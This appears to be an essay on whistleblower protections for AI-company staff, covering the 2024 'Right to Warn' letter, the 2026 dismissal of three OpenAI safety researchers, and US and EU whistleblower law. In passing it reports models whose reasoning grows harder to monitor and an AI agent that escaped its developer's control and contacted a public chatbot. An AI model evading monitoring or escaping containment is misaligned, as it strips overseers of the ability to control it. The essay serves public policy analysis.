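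The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support open criticism by staff. It also asked them to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against someone who goes public after the other routes have failed. The signers accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

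That summer, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate, senators asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and say who its whistleblower channels reported to. In August 2024, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki, another senator demanded records about agreements that had allegedly stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators.

OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was not clear at the time what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his version in an interview, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo about protecting model weights and algorithms from espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it.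 Before dismissing him, it questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. He says the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

OpenAI at least identified the act it objected to, so people could judge whether sharing a planning document deserved dismissal. Many thought it did not. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi suggests that being specific made the company look worse and may have influenced how it handled the next case. If so, the criticism gave OpenAI a reason to explain less.

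### A leak investigation in September 2026

The next case concerned Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before they joined or rejoined the company, they had started a paper on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. People can read this text to check what the model is planning, but only if it stays readable and reflects the model's actual reasoning.

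At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on the same investigation, and on a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. She had also coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter then popularised the term.

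On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI announced internally that it was looking for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked to see their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of leaking the information. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs.

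The officers found that some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal revealed the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI's statement that day named no one but accused three people of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

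### What each side says

The researchers answered a week later with a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say the article harmed their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source.

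In the letter, in posts on X and to reporters, they described the reasons OpenAI had given for firing them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's post at length, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes Balesni's account of his exit call.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
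|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
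| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him because he had been warning for months that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

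Their letter was milder than their posts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with those researchers, but did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable.

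Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

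### Applying the tests

OpenAI does worst at giving written reasons. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI's policy of keeping employment matters private explains why it tells the public so little, but not why it would withhold the reasons from the researchers themselves. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's 9 October reply does not claim the researchers knew about the further breach. Korbak's account is also hard to reconcile with the company's. He says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no other reason. OpenAI did not give that reason to Forlini.

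On consistency, the most useful evidence would be about the other employees whom security staff interviewed. If some of them had also written to outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs, OpenAI should be able to identify what the three did that the others had not. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, they reveal little about who leaks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the people under investigation are leakers, that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages, and that 60% of innocent people do. The chance that a user of disappearing messages is a leaker is then

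(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045/0.615, or about 7%.

If only 10% of innocent people use disappearing messages, the chance that someone who uses them has leaked rises to about 32%, which would justify further investigation but hardly dismissal for leaking. A company may still ban these messages for work, because nobody can check afterwards what was shared, and an innocent employee loses the best proof that she shared nothing secret.

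The timing can support either side. The investigation followed a leak, which is an ordinary reason to start one, but all three researchers had recently expressed alarm in public. So had many colleagues who kept their jobs, as 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing AI development. Others were also worried about Astra. OpenAI itself acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor, according to a senator's letter of 9 September (U.S. Senate, 2026), and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly warned about the trend. It seems unlikely that the researchers lost their jobs because of their opinions alone. They had also worked unusually closely with outsiders, which can lead to leaks but also helps outsiders find out whether a company is safe. Managers who feared a leak would therefore have suspected them, as would managers who disliked the oversight.

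Whether Wang's dismissal was proportionate depends on facts that OpenAI has not made public. If her account is complete, the company dismissed her for an accident that its own IT department had made possible and that she reported at once. OpenAI says it forgives mistakes like that, so it must believe she did something more, but it has not said what.

No independent review of the dismissals has appeared. OpenAI's security team investigated, and its leaders decided. The Safety and Security Committee would be a better judge, since it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety practices across the company. It could examine the phone records and the alleged violations in confidence, hear the three researchers, and publish a short conclusion without revealing secrets.

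Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, or shown that any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider or that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views on safety. The researchers mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He bases part of his own scepticism on OpenAI's record, which is a fair reason for suspicion but cannot show what these three people did. OpenAI resumed its frontier training the day the dismissals became public, but the published accounts do not connect the two events, and none of the three researchers is on record as opposing the restart.

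### The effect on the people who stayed

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has confirmed his claim. But dismissals can frighten people even when they are justified. An employee who does not know which conversation got her colleagues fired will probably avoid all such conversations, including the permitted ones.

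A clear rule would reduce that fear. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, it told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An engineer can follow that rule without guessing what her managers will later think of what she shared.

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which the researchers had feared it would cut off. But the access is narrower than Sam Altman had promised. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what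 employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An engineer with doubts about a restart now has a better idea of whom she may approach. But the conversation will not help her if she is afraid of her employer, because her employer has to know about it beforehand.

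Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November.

Their letter cites a New York Times report of a warning that bears more directly on restarts. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees had identified the same weakness that the company spent August repairing. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most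 capable models until independent oversight existed, but OpenAI says it had already resumed training four weeks earlier.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific protection for AI staff in the United States. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most evaluators and people who build safeguards. It may leave out an engineer who trains models or runs servers, and it does not cover contractors.

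Such an employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a danger the law lists, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

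Under SB 53, if an employee sues and shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that had given no specific reason at the time would find that harder. The three OpenAI researchers probably had jobs that the law covers, but it does not list METR as a recipient of protected reports, so a claim under this section would have to rest on concerns they had raised with their managers or other listed recipients.

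California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or who refuse to take part in illegal acts. It does little to protect someone who objects to a decision they think is lawful but dangerous.

New York and Illinois go further. New York's general labour law protects workers who report, object to or refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, including members of Congress, but must usually try to notify their employer before going to a public body. The state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section of its own. Illinois's Whistleblower Act was amended to protect good-faith reports of similar dangers from January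 2025. These laws mainly help people who work in those states, but most frontier AI engineers in the United States work in California.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers can report inside the company or to the authorities, including through a confidential online tool run by the EU's AI Office. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, even if it isn't illegal. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes a worker who has reported must prove that it had other justified grounds. An engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on these rules to save her job, even if her company sells its models in Europe.

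The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in American law. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no one has broken a law. It does not appear to have passed by late 2026. This is consistent with the House Democrats' letter, in which they asked Altman for a promise instead of reminding him of a federal duty.

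Federal law could also weaken the state protections. Wiblin reports that the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if California's whistleblower section survived, companies would have fewer duties, so employees would have fewer violations to report.

### An engineer who thinks a restart is reckless but legal

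Suppose an evaluator at a large Californian company believes the company is about to restart training too soon. An agent escaped two weeks ago, the repair has been tested for only one day, and nobody watches the monitors at night. She knows of no law that forbids the restart. A colleague who does the same job in the company's New York office shares her view.

| Whom they tell | The evaluator in California | Her colleague in New York |
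|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic | Protected if he reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific |
| The state's Attorney General | Protected on the same condition | Protected, usually after he has tried to tell the company |
| A member of Congress | Unclear, because SB 53 does not define "a federal authority" | Protected, usually after he has tried to tell the company |
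| METR or another outside assessor | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected |

The evaluator's main difficulty is the size of the harm. When OpenAI's agent got out in September 2026, it sent questions to a public chatbot, which is far short of 50 deaths. If she had warned only of that, SB 53 might not have protected her. She would have to explain how an agent that got out through the same gap could, for instance, attack a hospital network, and why that is a material risk and not just conceivable. She does not have to be right, but she needs reasonable cause. A written note setting out the steps from escape to harm would serve her better than saying in a meeting that she is uneasy.

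She should also read what her company has published, because it can make a reckless restart illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework promises a review after a serious incident and the company skips it, she can report a violation without proving any danger. The gap in the companies' frameworks limits this option, because a company whose framework has no procedure for restoring a system breaks no promise when it restores one carelessly.

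Legal protection for an engineer's report does not necessarily cover how she gathered the information. The company may be able to dismiss her for searching folders she has no right to open or for copying far more than her report needs. Federal trade secrets law gives her immunity if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. A complaint that the restart is reckless would not qualify by itself, so she should see a lawyer before she hands over documents, and describe the danger without them if she can.

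An engineer's doubt may also be moral. She might accept the company's estimate of a 1 in 200 chance of escape but deny that it has the right to impose that risk on strangers. SB 53 would protect her if the possible escape amounted to a catastrophic risk, regardless of her moral reasons for objecting. If the likely harm were smaller, the California statutes would protect her only if she had reason to believe that the company was breaking the law. Otherwise, she could still raise the objection with her managers, but she would depend mainly on their goodwill.
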